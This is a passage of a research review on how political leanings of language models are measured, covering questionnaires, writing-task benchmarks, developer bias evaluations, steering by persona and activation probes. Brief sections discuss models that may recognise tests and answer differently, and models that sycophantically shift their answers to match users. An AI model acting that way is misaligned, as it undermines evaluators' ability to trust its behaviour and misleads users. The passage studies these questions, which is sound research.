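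The fit improved as models became larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data.

This kind of coherence is much weaker than constraint. A model that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. With 150 policies, the function has a separate average for each one, so it can rank universal health care first and the abolition of all gun laws second without any loss of fit. An ideal-point model has to fit a respondent's answers on all 150 with one θ. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that "coherence alone is not informative" without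 further limits on the utility function's form.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' preferences among 150 US policy proposals, then used PCA to compare the models with more than 30 politicians and party averages. The first component separated left from right, and the models clustered closely together. But Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians' preferences. If it exaggerated partisan differences, as the models in the survey simulations did, the tested models would have been compared with exaggerated versions of the politicians' positions.

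The models' utilities also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, the models learned their shared ranking from the same texts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ranking goes beyond the biases in those texts.

Other researchers have questioned what the forced choice measures. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined the widely discussed result that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Ratings on a four-point scale with no neutral option produced a ranking of countries, but adding a neutral fifth point made the scores much more uniform. Although this test concerned countries rather than policies, it shows that a stable ranking can depend on a format that doesn't allow ties.

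*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models. The basic result held up well. Utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 92.1% of those about policies. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the judges could detect extra effort.

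This is strong evidence against treating the utilities as goals that the models work towards. It is weaker evidence against their having political positions, because someone can favour a policy without writing a better incident report to promote it. But there is some evidence of a broader gap. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that a separate study by Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in the preferences models reveal through their choices.

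### A position or a package?

A model could give coherent liberal answers because it has a liberal position, or because it has learned which opinions go together and something in the prompt or its training leads it to give the liberal set. The simulated surveys support the second explanation of the coherence, since the same model gives tightly linked liberal answers for one persona and tightly linked conservative answers for another. The set of opinions it gives when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one might still be a property of the model.

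Departures from the package may therefore be more informative than coherence. A model that is liberal on most issues but reliably conservative on one can't be getting that conservative answer from the standard American liberal package. To count as reliable, the answer has to hold up across different sets of questions. On the 2022 survey questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.05 on gun control and 0.70 on abortion, both well to the right of most models. On the 2024 questions, it scored 0.99 on a scale that combined guns and policing, but -0.21 on abortion. Its unusual position on guns may be a real feature of the model, while its position on abortion seems to depend on the questions used. Repeating the gun questions with their political direction reversed would show whether a tendency to support or oppose proposals explains the score.

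Converse also described a dynamic kind of constraint, in which changing one opinion puts pressure on others. This suggests a more direct experiment. Suppose a model supports an assault rifle ban and abortion rights, and a researcher gives it good evidence that the ban wouldn't reduce deaths, without hinting at their own politics. If the model's opinions depend on reasons, it might stop supporting the ban and reconsider similar gun laws, but its answers on abortion should stay the same. If it is reproducing a package of opinions, doubts about the ban could make the whole conversation look conservative, and its answers on abortion would move to the right too. Many people might also fail this test, if Converse was right that they learn their opinions in packages.

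## Do questionnaire scores predict what models write for users?

People usually ask an assistant to draft an essay, explain a war or comment on the news, and rarely to rate the propositions of the Political Compass Test (PCT). If a questionnaire score reflects the model's own political lean, the same lean should appear in what the model writes for users, and a model that scores far to the left of another should usually write to the left of it too. The main test of a questionnaire's construct validity is therefore whether its scores predict what models write in ordinary use.

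### Evidence from sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this on 17 models for sexism, racism and morality, but not for politics. They paired an established questionnaire on each topic with a task that a user might set. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to US cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

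The questionnaires were moderately reliable. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged in most models. Reversing the order of the options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one.

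The scores also related to one another roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (-0.37). This is weak evidence for the resemblance, because with 17 models the 95% confidence interval for the 0.47 correlation runs from about zero to 0.78.

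The questionnaire scores did not predict how the models behaved in writing tasks. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so the models with the least prejudiced answers tended to show the most bias in their letters and recommendations. For morality, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but repeatedly praised women's warmth in the letters it wrote for them, a stereotype that can count against women in hiring.

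Model size may explain the negative result for racism. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on the questionnaire but make more unequal recommendations. Larger models probably know more about which answers people find acceptable and about who lives in which neighbourhood. That would lower their scores and make their recommendations more unequal, even without any hidden attitude. Whatever the cause, the questionnaire would have been a poor guide for choosing a fair housing assistant.

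Jung and colleagues list political leaning among the traits that still need testing, and there are reasons to expect a different result for it. Developers train models to reject openly racist statements, so a racism questionnaire may largely measure that training, whereas a political statement such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" has no answer that nearly everyone accepts. The study's correlations also show only whether a questionnaire ranks models correctly. If every model leaned left by a similar amount in both its answers and its essays, the correlation could be close to zero even though the questionnaire correctly identified every model as left-leaning.

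### Stance in realistic writing requests

In 2024, researchers found that models often avoid a questionnaire's listed options when nothing forces them to choose. This led much the same team to study ordinary writing requests in *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). They started from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. Annotators turned the requests for writing help into 3,916 templates, replacing the subject with a blank and removing any slant but keeping the original spelling and phrasing. The researchers also drew 212 issues from the messages and wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".

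Combining the templates and issues gives about 2.5 million prompts. The researchers tested eight models that were current in November 2024 on 1,000 of the templates, collecting five replies to each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the eight, classified each reply as only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral or ambivalent, mostly negative, only negative, or a refusal. The researchers checked its classifications against 500 replies that two of them had labelled by hand. It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly", but almost never positive with negative.

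Röttger and colleagues say that a model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of its replies to the neutral version fall into the same category. GPT-4o mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues by this definition. Its stance was positive on 67, negative on 44 and neutral on 69. Many of the negative stances are uncontroversial, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. But the model also consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, two issues that divide Americans.

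The researchers also measured whether models would take a side on request. When asked, GPT-4o mini usually wrote a positive text on 167 issues and a negative one on 197. The more positive its replies to the neutral version of an issue, the less often it wrote a purely negative text on request (a correlation of -0.65 across issues). So for this model, the default stance predicted which one-sided texts a user would have trouble getting.

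To measure partisanship, the team took 20 issues on which a popular website had collected votes from self-identified Democrats and Republicans. For each party, they subtracted the share of opponents from the share of supporters. For the models, they subtracted the share of negative texts from the share of positive ones. The models were closer to Democrats on all but three issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

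On ten issues the models scored as more extreme than voters of either party, but an extreme score can reflect consistency rather than strong views. A party's score falls when its voters disagree with one another. A model that writes a mildly favourable essay every time gets +1, the same as a party whose voters are unanimous.

These results lean left, as the questionnaire results do, and are the best evidence so far that the lean isn't confined to multiple-choice tests. They can't show that questionnaires rank models correctly, because Röttger and colleagues gave the models no questionnaire and the models wrote so similarly. The clearest differences were on Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to China's political system than the Western models were.

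The design also can't average out errors caused by an issue's wording. Its thousand templates even out the effect of asking for a poem or a speech, but each issue has only one neutral phrase. "Helping the homeless" already sounds like a good thing, so a model might write in favour of it under every template.

### Templates against more natural prompts

In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) tested how much such phrases matter. The study covers immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three international conflicts. Besides writing tasks, it includes requests for information and for the model's opinion. For each topic, Chalkidis made 450 prompts from templates and had Claude Opus 4.8 write another 450, using real messages as examples. In each set, a third of the prompts were neutral and the rest favoured one side or the other.

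Three people and three models then ranked prompts in sets of three (one real, one templated and one written by Claude) by how likely a person was to have typed them, with ties allowed. The people gave real and Claude-written prompts almost the same average rank (1.25 and 1.26, where lower is more realistic) and ranked templated ones behind at 1.53, but they agreed with one another only weakly. The models agreed much more, and ranked templated prompts last by a wider margin.

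Chalkidis then gave the templated and model-written prompts to GPT 5.4 mini, and three other models rated each reply from -2 to +2. The table covers only neutral prompts. Negative scores on climate change mean that replies stressed its urgency, and positive scores on the war in Ukraine mean that replies favoured Ukraine.

| Topic | Request | Templated | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Information | -1.63 | -0.39 |
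| Climate change | Opinion | -1.03 | -0.30 |
| Climate change | Writing | -1.56 | -0.06 |
| Ukraine | Information | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Ukraine | Opinion | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Ukraine | Writing | 1.36 | 0.02 |

Across all six topics, replies to neutral prompts were on average 0.48 points from the centre when the prompts came from templates and 0.07 when a model wrote them. Climate and Ukraine account for 85% of the divergence between the methods, and the average gap on the other four topics was about 0.1. Chalkidis attributes this to the phrases in the templates. The climate phrase mentioned "the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that the problem needs one, and the Ukraine phrase referred to "the Russian invasion".

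This convincingly explains why the templates gave such strong leans, but it doesn't show that the model-written prompts gave the right answer. Chalkidis told Claude to make the neutral prompts even-handed, and some of them seem to be requests for balance, such as a question about what fair solution both Israelis and Palestinians could accept. A model with a strong lean could still give a balanced reply to that.

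Replies to real prompts could help settle the matter. Chalkidis left them out because most combinations of topic, request and stance had too few real prompts. But seven combinations, all with a neutral stance, had more than 50 each, and three of these concerned climate change or Ukraine, where the two methods disagreed most.

The prompts that took a side also complicate the findings on sycophancy. When model-written prompts asked for information about immigration, GPT 5.4 mini averaged -0.02 for neutral users. The average moved to -0.78, in favour of immigration, for users who favoured it, but barely changed, at -0.04, for users who wanted less of it. In Törnberg and Schimmel's multiple-choice tests, by contrast, models moved much further for a conservative user than for a progressive one. Those tests used different models, and the users here revealed their views through the premises of a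 question instead of announcing a party. Still, a model may not accommodate users in its written answers as it does on a questionnaire.

### Do models recognise the test?

A questionnaire would also predict behaviour badly if models answered differently when they recognised a test. Chalkidis cites earlier research in which leading models distinguished tests from ordinary use better than chance. In the realism rankings, templated prompts got 24.7% of the first places from people but only 15.5% from models. Models therefore seem to spot templated prompts more easily than people do, and a numbered list of options is presumably even easier for them to spot.

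But as Chalkidis points out, the study doesn't show that recognition changes answers. The models that ranked the prompts were told to do so and had a real prompt for comparison. Nobody checked whether GPT 5.4 mini recognised a test while it was replying. The stance results also count against the idea that the model hides its lean whenever it recognises a test, because its replies to the more recognisable templates were further from neutral than its replies to the others. A model could adjust its answers in some other way, so a proper experiment would have to vary whether it recognises the prompt while keeping the political content the same.

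### How developers measure bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models with open-ended requests, but they look for different things. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode grades the replies from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looks for five faults:

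- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for that
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was small on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect, which could mean the models are more willing to join in with liberals, or that the liberal questions were more provocative.

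OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed signs of bias. That is a percentage of all replies, including those on non-political topics such as recipes and spreadsheets. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, for example, an overall rate of 0.01% would be compatible with bias in a tenth of the political replies.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as persuasive essays for opposite sides of an issue. A model is even-handed on a pair if it helps with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which acted as the grader, gave these scores:

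| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the Claude models had instructions in their system prompt to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grading on 92% of individual pairs, but both graders could be applying the same wrong standard. Their grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

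More recent Claude models score higher on even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic attributes the higher score to changes in how the model handles requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user of one.

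The definitions can conflict. Suppose a user asks for an essay in favour of gun control and the model adds a paragraph of objections. Röttger and colleagues would call this a subtle distortion, because the user didn't ask for the other side. Anthropic separately measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views, and treats a higher figure as better. If the user instead asks for an essay about gun control without specifying a side, and the model argues in favour, IssueBench would record a positive stance and OpenAI would find one-sided coverage. Anthropic's method would not detect this, because it uses pairs of requests from opposing perspectives, so a model could get a perfect score and still argue the liberal case whenever the user left the choice open.

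OpenAI's and Anthropic's headline scores have no left-right direction, so a low bias score doesn't contradict a left-leaning questionnaire result. Three models allow a rough comparison. Törnberg and Schimmel found that between 70% and 77% of the default answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick were closer to Democrats, yet the models' even-handedness scores range from 66% to 94%. A similar questionnaire lean therefore doesn't guarantee similar treatment of the two sides, though the two studies set the models up differently and three models are too few to estimate a correlation.

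Models graded the responses in all of these studies, and human readers may apply a different standard. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics.

### Role-play under pressure

All the tests above examine one reply at a time. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts eight models through 20 role-plays on subjects such as unions, surveillance cameras and a sanctuary city. In four stages, the model reacts to a conflict, weighs competing loyalties, states under a deadline what is non-negotiable, and explains what it sacrificed. Three models judge the replies, including two of the eight under test, Grok 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They score each reply for commitment, from 0 (no stance) to 5 (a strong stance backed by action), and for ten traits such as egalitarianism and deference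 to authority.

Models took firmer positions under pressure. Their commitment averaged 3.08 when they answered a direct political question and 4.47 during the role-plays. Their overall left-right score hardly changed, with an average shift of 0.61 points between the first stage and the last on a scale from -100 (right) to +100 (left). They also became more sensitive to wording, and paraphrases of the same story produced more varied scores in the later stages.

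The models' positions on this scale are less certain. Seven of the eight scored left of centre and Grok scored right of it, but the paper gives Grok's average as -22.7, -7.81 and -17.84 in different places. The judges also scored a deliberately balanced reply at +15.5, so zero isn't the neutral point.

Khetan and Khetan attribute this to the judges, but the scoring formula may be the cause. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one, so careful, balanced replies score further left and blunt ones further right, whatever their politics. Moral certainty accounts for 7.9 of the 17.8 points in the last of Grok's three figures.

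Role-play also differs from ordinary use. A story in which the model must state non-negotiables pushes it to take a side, much as a forced-choice question does, and it may take the side that suits the character. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't separate the character's positions from the model's own. After the story about surveillance cameras, Grok wrote that it had stayed in character as a "privacy absolutist", but then said this wasn't a performance because it reflected its own programming.

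## What does the ease of steering a model by prompt show?

Role-play makes it hard to tell a character's positions from the model's own, but it shows how far a prompt can move a model's answers. Researchers call this steerability and disagree about what it means. Some think an easily steered model must have shallow political positions, since a few words can replace them, while others think it must have a rich grasp of politics, since it can produce arguments for every side.

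### Commitment and competence

Those who think a model's political positions are shallow because prompts can change them are applying a standard we use for one another. If someone drops an opinion as soon as a stranger objects, we doubt that they really held it, and we wouldn't use it to predict what they will do next. Alali and colleagues similarly infer that Mistral 7B's political stances are weakly held, because it changed its stance on 19 of their 24 issues under different prompts.

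The argument for the opposite reading is that a model needs knowledge to express a range of political views. A debating coach who can write a good speech for either side probably understands an issue better than someone who can only repeat one side's slogans. Likewise, a model that can't answer as a conservative may lack the concepts to do so. The proposed measure of ideological depth follows this reasoning in counting readiness to follow political instructions as a sign of depth.

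Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different properties. Resistance to pressure in a conversation is evidence of a model's commitment to its default positions, while range is evidence of its competence at working out and applying positions on request, whether or not it favours them.

A test can easily mistake a model following its task for a model with a shallow belief. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) discusses a criterion from Kabir and colleagues, who treat a model's ability to defend a position under argument as a sign of how deeply it holds that position. By that criterion, a model that chooses to debate against its earlier opinion may seem to have held that opinion only shallowly. But it may have picked the side it could argue more persuasively, as its task required.

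### What a study can report

A single figure for steerability hides most of what a researcher would want to know. Here are invented scores for two models on a scale from -10 (left) to +10 (right):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | -3 | -3 |
| Far-left persona | -8 | -4 |
| Moderate-left persona | -5 | -4 |
| Moderate-right persona | +3 | -2 |
| Far-right persona | +7 | 0 |
| Refusals with a persona | 2% | 30% |
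| Default answers kept after a counter-argument | 90% | 55% |

Reach is the furthest a model moves from its default in a given direction. Model A reaches 5 points to the left and 10 to the right, while model B reaches 1 and 3. Dispersion is the average distance from the default across all the personas. It is 5.75 for A and 1.5 for B.

Asymmetry is the difference between how far prompts move a model left and how far they move it right, and it depends on where the model starts. Model A moves twice as far right as left, but it started 7 points from the left end of the scale and 13 from the right, so it covered 71% of the available distance to the left and 77% to the right. The refusal rate also matters, because Model B's scores describe only the 70% of questions it answered.

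Stability under counter-argument is the only one of these measures that bears directly on commitment. Model A moves nearly four times as far as B when given a persona, but is much better at keeping its own answers when challenged. A researcher who took dispersion as a sign of shallowness would wrongly conclude that A is less committed than B.

### How far personas move a model

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models answer the PCT as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a historian from Ankara or a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Most answers stayed in the left-libertarian quarter, but the scores covered 14% to 49% of the compass depending on the model, and larger models generally covered more.

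One model can have greater coverage but lower dispersion than another. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of the compass and the 8B version 35%, but the larger model's scores were on average slightly closer to their mean (1.45 points away, against 1.52). With 200,000 personas, a small number of unusual ones can add a lot of coverage while barely affecting the average distance.

The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The table shows the average shift for three of the models. Positive figures mean a move to the right or towards authority.

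| Model | Label | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right-authoritarian | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left-libertarian | +2.83 | -0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Right-authoritarian | +5.55 | +6.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Left-libertarian | -1.77 | -2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right-authoritarian | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Left-libertarian | -0.90 | -1.89 |

The two large models moved several times as far towards the authoritarian right as towards the libertarian left, partly because they were already on the libertarian left. The small Qwen model moved right on economics under both labels, and further under the left-wing one. Two other small models also moved right when told to be left-libertarian. In American usage "libertarian" suggests free markets, so these models may have responded to that word and ignored "left". A study that reported only the distance moved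 would count this movement in the wrong direction as steerability.

### Does the range matter more than the default?

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's default position "barely matters in deployment" compared with how far prompts can move it. In May 2026 they tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote 12 personas, each described in 70 to 250 words in the system prompt, covering the economic left, the economic right, libertarianism and authoritarianism at three strengths each. Every model answered a 70-item questionnaire ten times with each persona and ten times without one, which gave 63,700 answers.

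They define a model's dispersion as

D = (1/12) Σ ‖x(c) - x(0)‖,

where x(c) is its average position with persona c, x(0) is its average position without a persona, and the bars mean straight-line distance. Positions have an economic and a social coordinate, each from 0 to 100. Dispersion ranged from 24.0 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 33.3 for Kimi K2.

The choice of persona explained 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while stable differences between models explained less than 3% of either. These are shares of the same total, so choosing personas that span the political spectrum increases the personas' share and reduces the models' share. Bućan and colleagues accept that this choice partly explains the personas' large share, but deny that it explains the models' small one. Suppose personas contribute a variance of 900 and models contribute 25, so that the models' share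 is 2.7%. If every persona moved the answers half as far, the personas' contribution would fall to 225 and the models' share would rise to 10%, even though the models' default positions had not changed. When Sakhawat and colleagues, whom Bućan and colleagues cite, kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance.

Bućan and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on these percentages. Whoever writes the system prompt can change a model's default position, but no prompt can fix a model's inability to take a certain position. A company that sets its own persona therefore has good reason to care about the range of positions a model can take. But people who use a model without a persona get the default, and asking for neutrality may not remove it. Debevc and colleagues found that a centrist persona left models'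 answers close to their defaults.

The paper also helps explain why other studies find models easier to steer to the right. On average, the strongest right-wing economic persona moved models 52 points and the strongest left-wing one moved them 38. But models ended up closer to the left-wing target (7.9 points away) than to the right-wing one (11.5), because most started on the left. Bućan and colleagues conclude that the larger shift to the right comes from the models' starting point and not from greater compliance with right-wing prompts.

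The models' starting point explains the uneven effect of personas less well for authority than for economics. On the questionnaire's scale from authority (0) to liberty (100), the models' average score was about 56 by default. The strongest authoritarian persona lowered it to about 6, and the strongest libertarian persona raised it to about 85. The models therefore moved 89% of the available distance towards authority but only 67% of the distance towards liberty. Something other than the starting point must account for this difference, and it may be that the authoritarian persona was more extreme.

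Dispersion also partly reflects how often a model gives neutral answers by default. Without a persona, Qwen 3.6 Max chose the questionnaire's neutral option for 82% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for 6%. Qwen had the second-highest dispersion and Gemini the second-lowest. When a persona leads a mostly neutral model to choose other answers, the model's score can move a long way even if its political range is no wider than another model's.

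Stronger wording didn't always move models further. Five of the seven models scored less left-wing on economics when prompted as a revolutionary leftist than as the next milder persona. Bućan and colleagues see this as evidence against pure sycophancy, since a model that only mirrored the prompt should have kept moving left. But a revolutionary might well reject a moderate left-wing proposal for not going far enough, and the questionnaire would then score that more radical answer as less left-wing. They don't rule out that the questionnaire or the prompts caused the effect.

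### Holding a position under argument

Kabir and colleagues used arguments to test how firmly models hold their opinions. They gave 19 economic propositions from the PCT to 12 models, three of which they had trained towards the right. Each model answered in free text, then answered again with an argument about the proposition attached. The researchers called an opinion "true" if it survived the argument and "pretending" if it did not. They repeated the test with the models playing either a left-wing or a right-wing person.

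The researchers report that models were consistent on between 58% and 95% of topics. They count a topic as consistent if the model holds firm in one direction in at least one of the three conditions and never holds firm in the other direction. A model can therefore fail to hold firm in two conditions and the topic still counts, so the range doesn't measure the share of opinions that survived. Without a persona, the left-leaning models kept only 48% of their opinions and the right-leaning ones 58%.

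A model that gives way to an argument was not necessarily pretending, since the argument may have been a good one. Some answers may also have changed by chance. The model tended to give way on opinions where its replies varied most in meaning when the researchers repeated the question. The best measure of this variation separated the opinions that changed from those that didn't with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kabir and colleagues take this as a sign that models pretend when they are uncertain. But an unstable answer will sometimes change regardless of the argument, so the test needs a comparison in which the model answers again without one.

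The same study shows that a model can argue convincingly for a political position without being committed to it. The researchers asked GPT-4o to pick out replies by models that were role-playing the opposing political side. It identified only 9% of left-leaning models' right-wing replies as pretence.

More capable models also change their answers, and which of them changes more depends on the test. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models read long political texts and then repeated a survey of 51 political questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5% and GPT-OSS-120B 6.7%. In debates about moral dilemmas and safety, however, GPT-5 changed more often than Claude (54.7% against 24.9%). The debates differed from the reading test in both subject and kind of pressure, so we can't tell which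 difference reversed the order.

Geng and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS-120B's low figure to a limited ability to learn from long texts. If they are right, the model resisted the reading best because it took in less of it. Any test that equates resistance with depth therefore has a serious flaw, since a model that ignored everything in its prompt would get a perfect score.

### Adopted belief or mimicry?

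If a persona prompt produces only mimicry, further training might produce something closer to a belief. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, compared prompting and further training in three small base models (Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B). They tried to steer the models toward five positions, from "Progressive-Left" to "Conservative-Right", using a prompt that named the position, training on politicians' statements and related material, or both.

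Training separated the positions much more clearly than prompting did. On the PCT's economic axis, the gap between the progressive-left and centrist versions was 2.4 points with a prompt alone and 7.4 with training alone. Adding a prompt to the trained models made little difference. But base models are poor subjects for a test of prompting, and the instruction-tuned models in the persona studies moved much further when prompted.

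The evidence from a more practical task is weaker. The researchers asked each version whether it would co-sponsor 1,000 bills in Congress and compared its choices with those of real politicians. In their results table, they mark 13 of the 15 trained versions as matching the intended group, against 8 of the 15 prompted ones. But they define a match as a score within one standard deviation of the group's average, and by that definition 7 of the 15 versions match for each method.

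None of these tests challenged the models' answers, so better mimicry could explain all the gains from training. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did challenge models' answers in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, though with historical characters. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers each in the voice of a figure such as Charles Darwin. The trained models identified as their characters 98% of the time. The researchers then inserted into a model's reply a false claim that its character would have believed, and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The models defended the claim only 14% of the time. A more elaborate form of character training raised this to 62%.

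Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed the challenge in *Believe It or Not* to measure how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted. The results are strong evidence that a model can play a character convincingly without any commitment to the character's views. They may not carry over fully to politics, because a model playing Darwin has to defend claims that conflict with well-established facts, while a model playing a conservative often doesn't.

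### Politics or obedience?

A shift is hard to interpret without a control, even as a measure of competence. A model that moves right when given a conservative persona may be applying conservative ideas, or the prompt may have changed its answers in a cruder way, for example by making it agree with statements more often.

Bućan and colleagues tested whether a prompt's length alone moves the scores. They gave DeepSeek V3.1 a 228-word persona with no ideological content, called "The Reflective Inquirer". It moved the model by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four most extreme political personas. This rules out length as the main cause, at least for one model, but the model could still have been obeying the political personas, since the neutral one gave it no opinions to obey.

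Reversing the questions is a more demanding check. For *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 yes/no questions about economic and personal freedom. They tried to steer models with system prompts that named an ideology or listed its positions on nine topics, and with example answers on those topics in the user's message. The system prompts had little effect on most models. The example answers had more effect, mainly on economic questions.

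The researchers then rewrote the questions so that "yes" became the answer against freedom. If the examples had conveyed an ideology, the models should have switched from "yes" to "no". Instead, most models shifted in the political direction opposite to the one expected. Only Gemma 2 2B and the two small GPT-5 models still shifted as expected.

Averaging the results from the original and reversed questions, as in Faulborn and colleagues' test, cancels a tendency to answer "yes". Suppose a model shifted by +12 on the original questions and -8 on the reversed ones, measured in the same political direction. The average, +2, would reflect the questions' political content. The other 10 points of the original shift would come from the answer format.

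The cause of the reversal is unclear. The examples mixed "yes" and "no" answers at random for each ideology, so the models weren't just copying the more common answer. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that models may have recognised this kind of question from their training data.

Their final experiment mixed original and reversed questions. The GPT-5 models still moved on both axes, but Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. The same model moved by five to seven points when Bernardelle and colleagues labelled its personas "right-authoritarian". That label names the ideology, whereas a model given examples has to infer it. The two studies also used different questions and scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but how easily a model can be steered clearly depends on the method as well as the model.

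Shifts on issues that the prompt doesn't mention are better evidence of political knowledge. In a follow-up by Bućan and colleagues, personas specified only a view of economics and a view of government. The models' scores on tradition and progress also differed across the four personas, by 32 to 62 points depending on the model. Only the right-wing authoritarian persona moved every model to the traditional side. Following the prompt literally wouldn't produce this pattern, although part of it could arise because some of the questionnaire's items count towards more than one scale.

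A fuller control would compare a real ideology with an invented party whose positions on, say, ten issues follow no familiar pattern. A model that follows the prompt should reproduce both sets of positions equally well. On issues that neither description mentions, only the real ideology should move the answers in a predictable direction. This difference would measure how much the model has learned about the ideology beyond what the prompt supplies.

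That would still test competence. To test commitment, researchers could argue equally strongly against a model's default answers and against the answers it gives as a persona. If the model abandoned both equally often, the default would look like another persona. If it kept its default answers much more often, and did so with users of different politics, there would be good reason to treat those answers as the model's own.

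## Where are political positions represented inside a model?

Prompts and arguments test a model through its answers. In open models, researchers can also record the activations between prompt and answer, look for a pattern that tracks political views, and change that pattern without changing the prompt. If a model's political position is a structure in its activations that causes its answers, these methods should find it.

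A language model processes text in layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 2 7B), and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Part of that output comes from attention heads, small units that gather information from earlier tokens. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and each head outputs 128 numbers.

### Reading politics with a linear probe

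Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of political position in a model's attention heads. Their sample was the US president and everyone who served in the 2019–2021 Congress, 552 politicians in all. Each has a DW-NOMINATE score, an ideal point that political scientists estimate from votes in Congress, on a scale from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They asked the model for a statement by each politician, began the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the output of every head before the model continued.

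A linear probe turns one head's output, x, into a predicted score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

predicted score = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₂₈x₁₂₈.

Training finds the weights θ that minimise

Σ (y - θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖²,

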